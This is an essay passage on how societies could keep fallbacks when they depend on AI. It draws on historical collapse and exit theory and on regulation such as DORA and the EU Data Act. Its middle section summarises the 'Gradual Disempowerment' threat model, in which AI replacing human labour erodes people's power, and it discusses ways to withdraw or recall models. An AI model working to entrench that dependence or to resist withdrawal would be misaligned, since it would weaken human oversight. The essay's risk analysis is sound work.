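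Moving to the countryside would also be harder. More than half of the world's people live in urban areas, and Kemp cites a projection that about two thirds will by 2050. Each rural resident would then have to take in two newcomers, compared with one newcomer for every nine rural residents in the Roman case. Many rural residents don't farm either.

The land would also yield less. British wheat farmers harvested about 2 tonnes per hectare in 1900, when they had good seed, manure and horses but little synthetic fertiliser and no modern pesticides. They now usually harvest between 7 and 8. Farmers who lost all their industrial supplies might still harvest more than 2 tonnes, because they would have better varieties and more knowledge than their great-grandparents, but they would lack the horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and breeding them again would be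 slow, since a mare carries a foal for eleven months and the foal can't do heavy work until it is about three years old.

Organic farms are a more hopeful comparison. They use no synthetic fertiliser, and their yields, averaged over many crops, are about 20 to 25% lower than on conventional farms. But they have tractors, and some of their manure comes from animals raised on conventionally grown feed, so a world without fertiliser factories would do worse. By common estimates, synthetic nitrogen fertiliser supports nearly half the world's population.

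People could make up part of the loss by eating the grain that now goes to animals, which is more than a third of the harvest. But world grain stocks usually cover only three to four months of use, and China holds a large share of them. Winter wheat sown in Britain in October is ready the following August, so a new farmer with no stored food has a fallback time of about ten months, far longer than anyone can go without eating. Potatoes would shorten this to three or four months, but only if the loss came in spring and somebody had kept enough seed potatoes.

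This supports Kemp's claim about a collapse of industrial society, but it gives no reason by itself to fear the loss of AI. If every AI model stopped tonight, the tractors and fertiliser factories would still be there. Instead of going back to ploughing with horses, people would need to run an industrial economy roughly as they did in 2020, when it supported nearly eight billion people without much help from AI. That way of working is recent and probably mostly intact, since dependence on AI still appears uncommon.

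### What AI could remove next

AI could remove that fallback by replacing the people who know how to run such an economy. Public administration is an obvious place for this to happen. A villager in fifth-century Britain had no state pension to lose when the officials left, but a pensioner today may have no other income. If a benefits office lost its AI system and had no assessors left, it could at least pay everyone the same amount as the month before. This would be unfair to people whose circumstances had changed and wouldn't help new claimants, but repeating payments takes very little skill. The office could do this for a few months while it trained staff, if the payment system still worked.

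Medicine has simple fallbacks for some work and almost none for the rest. In many poor countries, health workers with limited training use printed charts from the World Health Organization to recognise and treat common childhood illnesses. A hospital could adopt similar charts within weeks. But a chart can't replace the training of a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, which takes more than ten years, including medical school. If AI systems had read scans for a generation and were then withdrawn, hardly anyone would be able to interpret the scans.

 

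Software would cause less trouble at first, since existing programs would keep running, as the code Fable 5 wrote did. Over a year, though, hardware wears out, laws change and attackers find new weaknesses. The digital certificates that browsers use to verify a website now last 200 days at most, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Software can renew them without AI, but somebody has to repair that software when it breaks.

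Governments have already run short of people who understand old programs. In April 2020, when the pandemic sent unemployment claims soaring, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's systems still used. New Jersey could look for retired programmers, but if AI systems had written and maintained a program from the start, nobody would have known it well. A new team would have to work out what the program did before it could safely change anything.

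Losing the people who train experts would make all these problems last longer. A country with only a few radiologists has to split their time between reading scans and teaching, and every hour of teaching means patients wait longer.

These losses could eventually reach the food supply. A fertiliser factory needs electricity, gas, spare parts and deliveries, and each of those depends on software and people who can fix it. If AI systems ran all of them and nobody else could, losing AI would mean losing industrial farming, and the fall would be as long as Kemp fears. No country is close to this today. Losing industrial farming this way would take failures in several industries at once, each lasting longer than the industry's stocks and spare parts.

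### How fast people rebuild

There is a good case that modern societies would recover quickly. In Hiroshima, trams ran again on part of the network three days after the atomic bomb. West German industry was producing more by the early 1950s than before the war, although bombing had ruined many cities. American aid under the Marshall Plan helped, but it was small compared with the recipients' economies.

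John Stuart Mill explained such recoveries in 1848. A country wears out and replaces most of its goods within a few years anyway, he argued, so an invader who destroys them only makes people replace them sooner. As long as the people survive with their skills and their land, they have nearly everything they need to start again. West Germany also had more machinery left than one would have guessed from the ruins, since its factories had invested heavily during the war and much of their equipment survived the bombs.

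If a society lost AI after depending on it for a long time, its buildings and machines would be undamaged but the skills would be missing, which is the reverse of Mill's conditions. Post-war reconstruction is good evidence that skilled people can replace lost equipment, but very weak evidence that equipment can make up for lost skills. It would be more relevant if the loss came in the next few years, while most of the people who did the work before AI are still alive and many are still employed.

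Written knowledge is a stronger reason for optimism. Kemp points out that most people couldn't read until the nineteenth or twentieth century, and he told Wismayer that more than 80% now can. A Roman villager could learn to make glass only from a glassmaker. Today, libraries hold printed textbooks on farming, anatomy and electrical engineering, and most adults could at least start on them. The image of the ladder leaves out that development has added some rungs as well as removing others. Books are most useful for subjects that change slowly, such as anatomy. A textbook from 2020 would not explain a program that an AI system wrote in 2035.

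### When every country loses the same systems

After a failure shared by every country that used the same AI systems, books and machines would remain, but outside help might not be available. Stanford's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports that Byron Gray, who teaches Kemp's book there, discussed with students how earlier empires were contained, so that a crisis in North America could not reach Europe. That insulation no longer exists, and Tainter had similarly concluded in 1988 that a modern state could no longer collapse alone, because its neighbours would take it over or support it, and that the next collapse would therefore be global.

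In an older case of neighbours failing together, a network of trading states in the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East began to collapse around 1200 BCE. Kemp estimates that the collapse took less than a century. In Greece, the palaces had kept their accounts in a script called Linear B. Few people outside the palaces seem to have needed it, and it disappeared when the palaces did. The Greeks had no writing for roughly 400 years, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people on the coast of modern Lebanon. Wismayer reports Kemp's view that the end of the palaces prepared the way for the early democracy of Athens. Even if it did, that benefit came some seven centuries later.

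Even that failure was incomplete, since the Greek farmers survived and the Phoenicians kept writing. A shared loss of AI would probably be incomplete too, because some countries and offices will have adopted it late or kept their old methods. How much they could help depends on how quickly their skilled people can train others. At the training rate assumed for the benefits office, the number of skilled people triples every two years. If 5% of the experts the world needs are left, there will be enough in six years. With a tenth as many, or 0.5%, it would take ten years, only four years longer.

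Even six years is far longer than most patients or claimants could wait, so the reserve would shorten the disaster but not prevent it. The calculation also assumes that experts can teach anywhere, which is more realistic for reading scans than for assessing benefit claims under one country's laws. The reserves may also be in the wrong places, because people who still farm by hand live mostly in countries with few radiologists and software engineers. The world could therefore have millions of people who can teach others to grow maize but hardly anyone who can teach them to read a scan.

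## Leaving as protection, and why the comparison fails for digital systems

Some people in earlier societies moved out of a bad government's reach instead of waiting for it to collapse, and rulers who feared losing more of them had a reason to treat the rest better. Social scientists call this exit, which means leaving an authority, supplier or system instead of trying to change it from within. Depending on an AI system would be less dangerous if people could leave it in the same way, because its operator would have to keep them satisfied.

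### Where the losers could not get away

The best-known argument that exit limits power concerns the first states. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, asked why states arose in some farming regions and not in others. He defined a state as a central government that rules many communities and can tax them, draft their people and enforce laws. He thought war created states, but only where the losers had nowhere to flee.

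In most of the Amazon basin, villages lay at least 10 or 15 miles apart and nearly any stretch of forest would grow crops. Villages fought for revenge or prestige, and a defeated village could move deeper into the forest and live about as well as before. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 short valleys, each enclosed by mountains, sea and desert. Once they had farmed all the land, they fought over it. A defeated village often had to pay tribute to stay, which meant growing more food than before. Over time the winners absorbed the losers, then whole valleys, and eventually the Incas ruled all of Peru.

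Carneiro refined the theory to cover cases that didn't fit it. Along the Amazon River, some chiefs ruled many villages even though hundreds of miles of forest lay behind those villages. The river left fertile silt on its banks every year and was full of fish and turtles, so people who lost a war often submitted rather than move inland, where life was poorer. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the centre of the territory had neighbours on every side and could not easily move. They fought more and had stronger headmen than villages at the edge. Whether there is empty land therefore matters less than how much worse off people would be if they moved there.

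Carneiro admitted that his account of Peru was based on inference. Archaeologists have since found large settlements in the Bolivian and Ecuadorian Amazon, so parts of the basin were more crowded and better organised than his contrast suggests. He could reply that those places had unusually good soil, but explaining each exception this way makes his theory hard to test.

Luke Kemp calls the same idea "caged land". On The Great Simplification, he said that rulers must negotiate with people who can walk away. But he doesn't think caged land is enough to produce a state. Rulers also needed weapons that a small group could monopolise, such as bronze swords, and resources that were easy to see, steal and store, such as grain. People in New Guinea began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which don't keep, and never formed a state.

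People did leave Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis. Kemp estimates that it had 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants at its height around 1050 to 1100, under priests who practised human sacrifice. Within a few decades people began to leave, and half had gone within another fifty years. Just over a century later the city and much of the surrounding region were empty. Nobody recorded their reasons, so the priests' rule may have been only one of them.

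### Runaways in the hills

Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, applied the idea to an upland area of 2.5 million square kilometres between Vietnam and northeastern India, where about a hundred million people from minority groups live. Scott, a political scientist, argued that their ancestors were mostly runaways who had fled slavery, conscription, taxes and epidemics in the valley kingdoms over two thousand years. He thought they had chosen their crops, scattered villages and loose social ties partly to keep states away. Armies and tax collectors struggled in steep country, an obstacle he called the "friction of terrain".

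The valley kingdoms badly wanted these people back. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a blog post about the historian Victor Lieberman's response to Scott, describes the lowland states as seeking manpower and taxes that the highlanders tried to withhold. According to a review of Scott's book in La Vie des idées (2013), the kingdoms resorted to raids and slavery, and the Thai and Burmese states systematically tattooed their taxpayers, which presumably made runaways easier to identify.

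The hills were also an incomplete refuge. Wouters, who examined relations between hill peoples and the Ahom kingdom in northeastern India, argues that people in the relatively barren hills needed essential resources from the plains. Scott himself calls the written record of flight before 1500 somewhat speculative.

He also warns that his analysis makes little sense for the period after the Second World War, because roads, telephones, helicopters and information technology let governments reach the hills. Kemp notes that states now claim almost all habitable land. This kind of exit had therefore nearly disappeared before anyone depended on AI.

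### What makes a threat to leave work

The economist Albert Hirschman established exit as a concept in social theory. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he contrasted it with voice, which means staying and pressing for improvement, and argued that loyalty can persuade people to stay and fight. He extended the analysis to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). There he cited the Nambikwara of Brazil, who left a chief and joined another band if he was too demanding or failed to find enough food, so no chief could become very powerful.

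Together, these cases suggest that a threat to leave restrains a ruler if people have somewhere to go and can make a living there, and if the ruler needs them.

Suppose a farmer's field yields 100 a year. (The numbers are illustrative.) Land beyond the border would give him 70, and moving would cost him the equivalent of 10 a year, so he will stay as long as he keeps at least 60. The ruler can therefore take up to 40. If only poor land is left, worth 20 after the cost of moving, the ruler can take 80. Now suppose the ruler can buy a machine that works the field for 15 a year. He will never let the farmer keep more than 15, and if the farmer walks off to his poor land, the ruler loses nothing. With $v$ for what life elsewhere is worth, $r$ for what it would cost the ruler to lose the farmer and $k$ for what the farmer keeps, the two can agree only if

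$$v \le k \le r.$$

Good land nearby raises $v$, and the machine lowers $r$ from 100 to 15.

The formula assumes that the farmer is free to go, but a ruler who needs people may lock them in. Hirschman points out that open land can encourage slavery as well as freedom. If anyone can have a farm, nobody has to work for a landlord, so a landlord who wants labourers must force them. Governments that were losing people in the 1950s faced a similar choice. Ireland was losing 15 people per thousand each year by the end of the decade, and in 1958 it adopted a plan to attract industry and give people reasons to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open whether this was because of the plan or because Britain had fewer jobs to offer.

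Exit can also weaken the people who stay. Many would-be socialists and reformers left Europe for America in the nineteenth century, and Hirschman suspected that their departure made it safer for governments to extend the vote. A study of Italy before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But exit can strengthen voice too. Hirschman later acknowledged that East Germans fleeing through Hungary in 1989 encouraged those at home to protest.

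Elsewhere Hirschman wrote that he had at first treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty held people back. That assumption is much more realistic for a shopper changing brands than for a family crossing a mountain range.

### The American frontier

The most famous claim for exit is the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's argument, made in 1893, that free land in the West had made Americans individualistic and democratic. He called the frontier a "gate of escape from the bondage of the past". A related theory held that the land acted as a safety valve, because a badly paid worker in an eastern city could leave and start a farm.

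But the United States took the land from Native American nations through war, forced removal and treaties that it often broke, so the settlers' exit depended on expelling the people who already lived there. The settlers also still relied on the state's army and land titles. They were mostly escaping employers, landlords and crowded farming districts rather than the state itself.

Historians also dispute the safety-valve theory. Few factory workers had the money for the tools, animals and year's food needed to start a farm. In 1945 Fred Shannon estimated that for every industrial worker who moved to the land, about twenty farm people moved to the city. Defenders of the theory replied that western land still helped city workers by attracting farmers who would otherwise have competed for their jobs. Hirschman thought that the chance to go west may have been more myth than reality for many easterners,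 but that Americans learned from the myth to solve problems by leaving.

Turner saw the demand for primary elections, referendums and the popular election of senators as an attempt to replace the vanishing free land. In Hirschman's terms, Americans who could no longer leave would have to rely on voice.

### Leaving a digital system

A Burmese peasant could escape the king by climbing into the hills, because the climb was hard for tax collectors too. A hosted model works almost equally well at any distance from its supplier, as long as there is a network connection. Someone who emigrates may find that their new government uses a model from the same supplier.

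Individuals can't protect themselves much by giving up AI systems either. A person can delete a chatbot from their phone, but the hospital will still rank them with its triage model, and an employer may still use software to sort their job application. The Dutch families wrongly accused of benefit fraud had never chosen to use the tax authority's algorithm. European data protection law lets people ask for human involvement in some fully automated decisions. This is a kind of exit from the automated process, but it helps little if the office no longer employs anyone who could reach a different decision without the software.

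For some systems, the value of leaving depends on how many others leave too. Suppose someone has 100 contacts on a messaging service, each worth 1 to them, and each contact would be worth 1.2 on a better rival service. If $m$ contacts move, switching is better only when $1.2m$ exceeds $100-m$, so at least 46 contacts must move. Nobody wants to go first, even though all 101 people would be better off on the new service.

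Unlike a messaging service, an AI model can be almost fully useful to a lone user. But leaving alone becomes difficult again when people deal with each other through AI systems. A builder who gives up his AI agent may find that his suppliers now take orders only from agents. People who left villages in the past also needed company, because a family alone in the forest would have struggled. But villagers knew one another and could agree to leave together, as whole factions of the Kayapó in Brazil sometimes did after losing a fight. Such an agreement is harder for the users of a large digital service, who mostly don't know each other.

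A runaway farmer also took his labour and skills with him. Someone who leaves a digital service takes much less away from its owner. The service may have to delete their records, but that does not change a model already trained on their writing. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) quotes Kemp as calling data "a crucial new lootable resource". A thief can take grain only from people who keep producing it, but a company can reuse data for years after the person who produced it has left, so leaving withholds only new data.

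Meanwhile, the owners of digital systems have become able to leave too. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad, because a king who could no longer seize that wealth had to govern better. Hirschman observed that the same mobility later helped rich people block taxes and social reforms by threatening to move their money. An AI supplier can serve a country from abroad and threaten to stop if it dislikes a new law. If it did stop, a small country would probably lose more than the supplier. Governments keep some leverage over data centres on their territory, because these are expensive and can't be moved.

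### When the owner no longer needs people

The rulers in these cases lost soldiers, taxpayers or farm workers when people left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if AI systems can do nearly all of that work. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. As AI systems replace people, voting and consumer choice weaken, and so does the pressure people exert just by being needed.

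Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under, even if no AI system rebels. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and rivals that refuse lose business. A government that collects more of its taxes from automated firms depends less on workers' goodwill. These losses of influence can reinforce one another, since rich firms can influence laws and public opinion, which then affect who gets rich.

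In the farming example, this is the machine that lowers $r$ to 15. A strike is a temporary exit that works because the employer loses money while the staff are away. If an AI system can do their work, the employer can wait for the strike to end.

States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Their governments can pay soldiers and officials without taxing citizens much, and many give citizens little say. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions may outlast a government's need for taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, police officers and engineers, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would also outlast the need for citizens' labor.

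One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. That is true, but those rights depend on officials, judges and soldiers respecting them. Today these are people who can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would no longer risk refusal.

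A more hopeful reply is that AI systems could work for ordinary people too. A trustworthy assistant could warn its user about a harmful law and help thousands of users organise against it. This might make voice much stronger, but it would not remove the competition that drives the process, because an assistant that does what a company asks will also help it replace its staff.

Economists add that people would still find some work even if AI were better at everything, since computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earns most. But this doesn't mean the work would pay enough to live on. If a machine can do a job for 15, a person who needs 20 can't live on what the job pays.

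The argument's condition is far from being met, since most firms still use AI only lightly. But exit can lose its force much sooner than *Gradual Disempowerment* requires, because a system's owner only has to be able to replace the people threatening to leave, not all of humanity.

### Exits that partly survive

An open-weight model on one's own computer is the nearest digital equivalent to a farm in the hills. The developer can't switch it off or see what the owner does with it. But the owner still needs electricity, and chips that only a few companies can make. If a computer lasts five years, a town that stored two spares for each one in use might keep its models running for about fifteen years. By then the models would lack information about recent laws and medicines unless somebody had published newer models, and few communities could afford to train a large model themselves. Owners would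 also still be subject to other people's decisions. A benefits claimant could use a model to write an appeal, but the benefits office would still judge the appeal by its own methods.

Portable data makes it easier to change suppliers. European law lets people take the personal data they have provided to one service and give it to another, although this right generally doesn't cover what the first service has inferred about them. But just as a Nambikwara who joins a better band still has a chief, someone who changes suppliers still needs at least one that is willing to accept them.

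A government can go further by building its own data centres and running open-weight models in them. A foreign company could then no longer cut off the models that the country's tax office uses. But the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States restricts exports of the best chips. If deliveries stopped, the existing chips would keep working for some years, provided the country had enough power and engineers to run them.

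When a state buys the computers its AI runs on, the government becomes freer of its suppliers, but a citizen who dislikes the tax office's model gains nothing. That citizen may even lose a little protection, because an outside supplier can refuse to let a government use its model for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, while a government with its own model doesn't need a supplier's permission.

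When only some people leave, things can also get worse for those who remain. Hirschman noticed that complaints lose force when an organisation's most demanding customers leave. If patients who can afford it go to private clinics with human triage nurses, the public hospital will receive fewer complaints from people with influence.

### What the Amish still get from outside

The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, who limit technology by common agreement. Each congregation of a few dozen families sets its own rules. Most forbid members to own cars or connect their homes to the public electricity grid. Many allow people to hire a car with a driver, run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, or charge batteries from solar panels. They judge a device mainly by how it would affect family and community life, so a telephone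 may be acceptable in a roadside shed but not in the kitchen.

This solves the problem of who goes first, because the whole congregation decides together. It also preserves skills. Amish children learn to handle horses and build barns from adults who do both for a living, and those skills would be very useful in a country without fuel.

Even so, the Amish buy diesel, steel, glass, cloth and medicine from outside. In many settlements, most households no longer make their living mainly from farming and instead sell furniture or building work to other Americans. Those who keep cows usually have to chill the milk for the dairies that buy it. An Amish man with chest pain may well go to the same emergency department as everyone else, where the same triage model ranks him. If the hospital lost that model and had no nurses who could do triage without it, he would wait as long as his non-Amish neighbours.

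The Amish still live under the state's authority, and because they make up only roughly one in 850 Americans, they have little power to threaten it by leaving. Their protection comes largely from law. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed their children to leave school after the eighth grade, and Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension system. They won these rights by voicing religious objections to the government.

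The Amish example shows that a community can refuse a technology for generations and still grow. But the Amish buy from factories that other people run, so we can't conclude that a whole country could do the same. A group that avoided AI today would similarly depend on hospitals, suppliers and customers that use it.

### New frontiers

Some people hope to create new places to go. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposed in *The Network State* (2022) that online communities should buy land around the world and eventually win diplomatic recognition. He presents these projects as exits in Hirschman's sense. For now, any such land lies within an existing state, which can withdraw its permission. Honduras let investors create Próspera, a zone with its own rules on the island of Roatán, but its congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022 and its supreme court ruled them unconstitutional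 in 2024. Members of a network state may have skills that governments want, which gives them some bargaining power. But a community that meets, pays and governs itself online would be unusually dependent on digital suppliers.

Supporters of seasteads, floating settlements at sea, say people could tow their homes away from a government they disliked. Scott also saw the sea as a refuge and regretted leaving its nomads out of his book. Those nomads could fish and trade, but a modern seastead would need fuel, spare parts and a satellite connection, and navies would have to leave it alone. In 2019 a couple lived briefly in a floating cabin off Phuket, which they believed was outside Thai waters. The Thai authorities called it a threat to national sovereignty, and the navy towed it ashore.

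Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who campaigns for settling Mars, borrowed Turner's argument to claim that humanity needs a new frontier to stay free and inventive. Mars has plenty of room and no inhabitants to expel. But settlers would need machines to produce their air and water, and parts from Earth to repair the machines, probably for many decades. They would have some leverage, because a small colony could not easily replace an engineer, but they could not walk away. A settler who fell out with whoever controlled the air supply would be worse off than Carneiro's Peruvian farmers, because the desert around those farmers at least had breathable air.

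## Ways to keep withdrawal and fallback possible

Hardly anyone can get away from AI systems, so people who depend on them have to protect themselves where they are. A government wants to be able to take a dangerous model out of use, but a hospital wants a model that nobody can take away. If the model is hosted, the government can have it withdrawn, but the hospital can also lose it within minutes because of a fault or a dispute over terms. If the hospital keeps an open-weight copy instead, nobody can recall that copy, even if the model proves dangerous.

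### Compromises between hosted and open

| Form of deployment | How fast the developer can withdraw it | What happens if the developer's service or the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Minutes | It stops |
| Hosted by a cloud company | Minutes to hours, if the cloud company cooperates | It may survive a fault at the developer, but users lose it if the network fails |
| Leased copy on the user's computers | At once if the copy is online, otherwise when the lease runs out | It runs until the lease runs out |
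| Built into a device that accepts updates | When the device next connects | It keeps running |
| Open-weight copy | Never reliably | It runs as long as the user has power and working hardware |

A leased copy would be an encrypted model that runs only with a current permit from the developer, much like some offline software licences. Suppose each permit lasts 30 days and the copy renews it every night. If the developer's service fails, the hospital has at least 29 days before its model stops. If the developer orders the copies to stop, those online stop at once and disconnected ones run for at most 30 more days. A longer permit protects the hospital through a longer outage but slows a full recall, so a developer might grant long permits for triage models and very short ones for models that are good at hacking. A skilled owner might still extract the unencrypted weights, and a bankrupt developer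 can't renew permits unless it has left the keys with someone else.

Keeping withdrawal possible conflicts with keeping a fallback only when the fallback is itself an AI system. Nurses who can rank patients unaided protect the hospital from an outage and make it easier for a regulator to withdraw the model. An AI fallback need not be the newest model. If an old open-weight model has circulated for years without causing serious harm, keeping one more copy in a hospital adds very little danger.

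### Drills and reserved work

Switching off the AI system on an ordinary day is the most direct way to find out whether a manual fallback works. In the benefits office from the earlier example, which receives 1,000 claims a day and can assess 200 by hand, a one-day drill would leave 800 claims waiting, and these would take four more days to clear. A smaller drill, in which staff take 200 claims and the system handles the rest, leaves no backlog. But it doesn't test whether staff can pick out the urgent claims when all 1,000 arrive at once, so the office would still need a full drill occasionally.

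Software companies have gone further. Around 2010, engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, so that weaknesses appear while engineers are at their desks. This suits a company with plenty of spare servers, but a hospital would first have to bring in and pay extra nurses.

A fallback also needs people who do the work often enough to stay good at it. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. This was a fairly easy case of recovering a skill, because the gap was short and the Navy could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

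The benefits office could avoid such a gap by having staff assess some claims without AI. Suppose 20 staff each do this one day in four, at 10 claims a day. Together they handle 50 claims on a normal day. If the system failed, all 20 could switch to this work and handle 200 claims a day, enough for the 150 urgent ones. The practice takes up the time of five full-time staff. At $50,000 a post, that costs $250,000 a year, or $1 for each of the 250,000 claims that arrive in a year of 250 working days. These figures are illustrative, and the cost is this low only if the 20 staff have other useful work on their remaining days that they can drop in an emergency.

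The office can also use the same 50 claims to check whether the AI system is making mistakes. It can pick the claims at random, run the system on them too without showing staff the results, and compare the two sets of decisions every evening. If the system began to get 10% of claims wrong, that would be about five of the 50, and staff should disagree with most of those. Shelby proposes that firms set limits for correctness as well as for downtime, and decide in advance how many errors count as a failure.

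In medicine, keeping doctors in practice by having them work without AI may harm patients. If an AI system helps doctors find growths in 8 more patients per 100, the usual estimate for colonoscopy, doing a fifth of procedures without it would miss growths in about 1.6 more patients per 100 overall. With X-rays and other scans, doctors can read the image first and look at the AI system's answer afterwards, so every patient still benefits from the system. But a doctor who expects the system to check may look less carefully.

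How much practice people need is unclear. The simulations by Park and colleagues are too unreliable to settle it, and nobody seems to have compared organisations that reserve work for people with similar ones that don't.

### Second suppliers and local copies

An organisation with two AI suppliers can put a common interface between them and its own programs, so that engineers can switch supplier by making a change in one place. Shelby recommends this, along with avoiding features that only one supplier offers. The organisation gives up some useful features and has to test every prompt on two models. The interface can also fail and cut the organisation off from both suppliers.

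The interface can't move everything. Yu, the IDC analyst, told ITPro that as far as he knew, login credentials and the state of an existing conversation could not simply pass to another model. A nurse halfway through discussing a patient with one model would have to start again with the other. The best evidence that a prepared switch works comes from Notion, which moved its customers' agents off Fable 5 on the evening Anthropic suspended it. But Notion moved them to another Anthropic model, so it didn't have to change supplier.

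Sending a tenth of the daily work to a second supplier would regularly test that fallback. If the second supplier's model is worse, that tenth of the work will be done less well. Using both suppliers protects the organisation from the loss of one, but not from a fault or ban that affects both.

A local copy of an open-weight model covers some of those cases. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, but the largest open-weight models need racks of expensive chips. Even a large local model is of little use in an emergency department unless somebody has already connected it to the patient records and tested it on the hospital's own patients.

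A local system needs checking after a restart to make sure it is safe to use. Yu advises checking its answers for a while, since the same question doesn't always get the same answer. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, warns that after an attack that corrupts a system's data, restoring the latest backup may bring the corruption back. An organisation therefore needs several dated backups and a set of test cases with known answers. Thiemann also suggests deciding in advance on a "minimum viable company", the services that must return before the firm can operate. For AI agents, these could include the accounts and digital keys they use to log in to other software.

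### Staged deployment

A government can also introduce an AI system in stages. Suppose a country has ten benefits offices of equal size, and nine adopt the system while the tenth keeps working by hand. Officials can compare the tenth office's errors and costs with the others' to see what difference the AI makes, as Gans's case for partial adoption suggests. The tenth office also keeps staff who can teach others to do the work by hand. If the number of skilled staff triples every two years, as assumed earlier, that office could supply 90% of the assessors the country needs within four years.

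During those four years, the tenth office could handle two thirds of the country's urgent claims, if 15% of claims are urgent and it sets aside everything else. Keeping this reserve for the country mainly burdens people in the office's area, who may get slower decisions for years. Rotating the role among the offices would be fairer, but staff in each office would lose their skills between turns.

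Staging is also useful for updates. After its faulty update of July 2024, CrowdStrike said it would release that kind of update to small groups of customers first. Staging slows the delivery of urgent repairs, and it catches only faults that appear quickly, so a two-week trial would not reveal a loss of skills that takes an office twenty years.

### Cash and paper

Cash and paper records keep working when networks fail. On 28 April 2025, a blackout stopped card payments in much of Spain and Portugal, but people with cash could still buy food in the shops that stayed open. In May 2021, criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals fell back on paper records, which kept essential care going, but they cancelled many appointments. The service needed about four months to restore its systems.

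Fallbacks such as cash become more expensive per use as fewer people use them. The European Central Bank estimated in 2012 that payments in shops and between people and firms cost 13 EU countries almost 1% of their output, with cash accounting for about half. Much of the cost of cash is for machines, vans and vaults, which cost nearly as much when they handle half as many notes. As cash use falls, banks close cash machines, and more people stop carrying cash. Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services since 2021, so the banks, and presumably their customers, pay to keep cash available as a fallback.

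Paper records have to be recent to be useful. A hospital can print a summary of every inpatient each morning, or keep a read-only copy of its records on a few computers with their own power supply. Either option costs little but creates more copies that could be lost or stolen. Neither cash nor paper replaces judgement, however. A clerk can write down a claim on a form but still has to decide whether to pay it.

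### What the rules require

Financial firms in the European Union have some of the most detailed duties to plan for leaving a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers AI systems that support financial services. DORA requires a firm to have an exit strategy for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, and its exit plan must be "sufficiently tested". Before signing a contract, it must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

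FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, a trade article, notes that DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit. It warns that lawyers often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unrealistic timetable. A bank can also plan to exit one AI supplier by moving to another. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business running, and these could be manual, but it doesn't specifically require anyone at the bank to be able to do the work without AI.

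DORA also lets national authorities, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical IT supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. That power will be easier to use if the firms have tested their exit plans.

British rules start from the service rather than the supplier. As Shelby explains, a financial firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption. It must then show that it can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Regulators tie the limit to intolerable harm, so an impact tolerance is close to a tolerable outage. A firm that relied on an AI system with no fallback could not show this if losing the system for longer than the limit were a plausible scenario. But firms set their own limits and may run some tests as tabletop discussions, which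 would not reveal that staff had forgotten how to do the work.

The EU Data Act's rules on switching cloud suppliers have applied in every sector since 12 September 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), contracts must let a customer move to another supplier or to its own computers within 30 days, after at most two months' notice, and the supplier must give reasonable help. Deloitte Legal adds that the 30 days can be extended to seven months in exceptional cases, and that suppliers may still charge customers proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. From 12 January 2027, suppliers generally may not charge for switching, according to the law firm Kennedys.

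This makes a planned migration cheaper but does little in an emergency. A right to move within three months doesn't help a hospital that can go only four hours without its triage model. Customers can take their data, but the supplier may withhold data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX. The supplier would presumably keep the model too.

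According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), it was unclear in July 2025 whether the Data Act's switching rules cover AI sold as a service. The European Commission proposed amending the Act that November (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission*, 2025), so the details of the rules may change.

As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators of critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review that plan every year. Before a full shutdown, they would have had to consider the disruption it might cause.

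Montana legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill in April. The enacted version requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A plan prepared under federal rules satisfies this requirement. The duty applies only to AI systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", a phrase the Act doesn't define. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. However, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title about requiring shutdowns, which could mislead readers.

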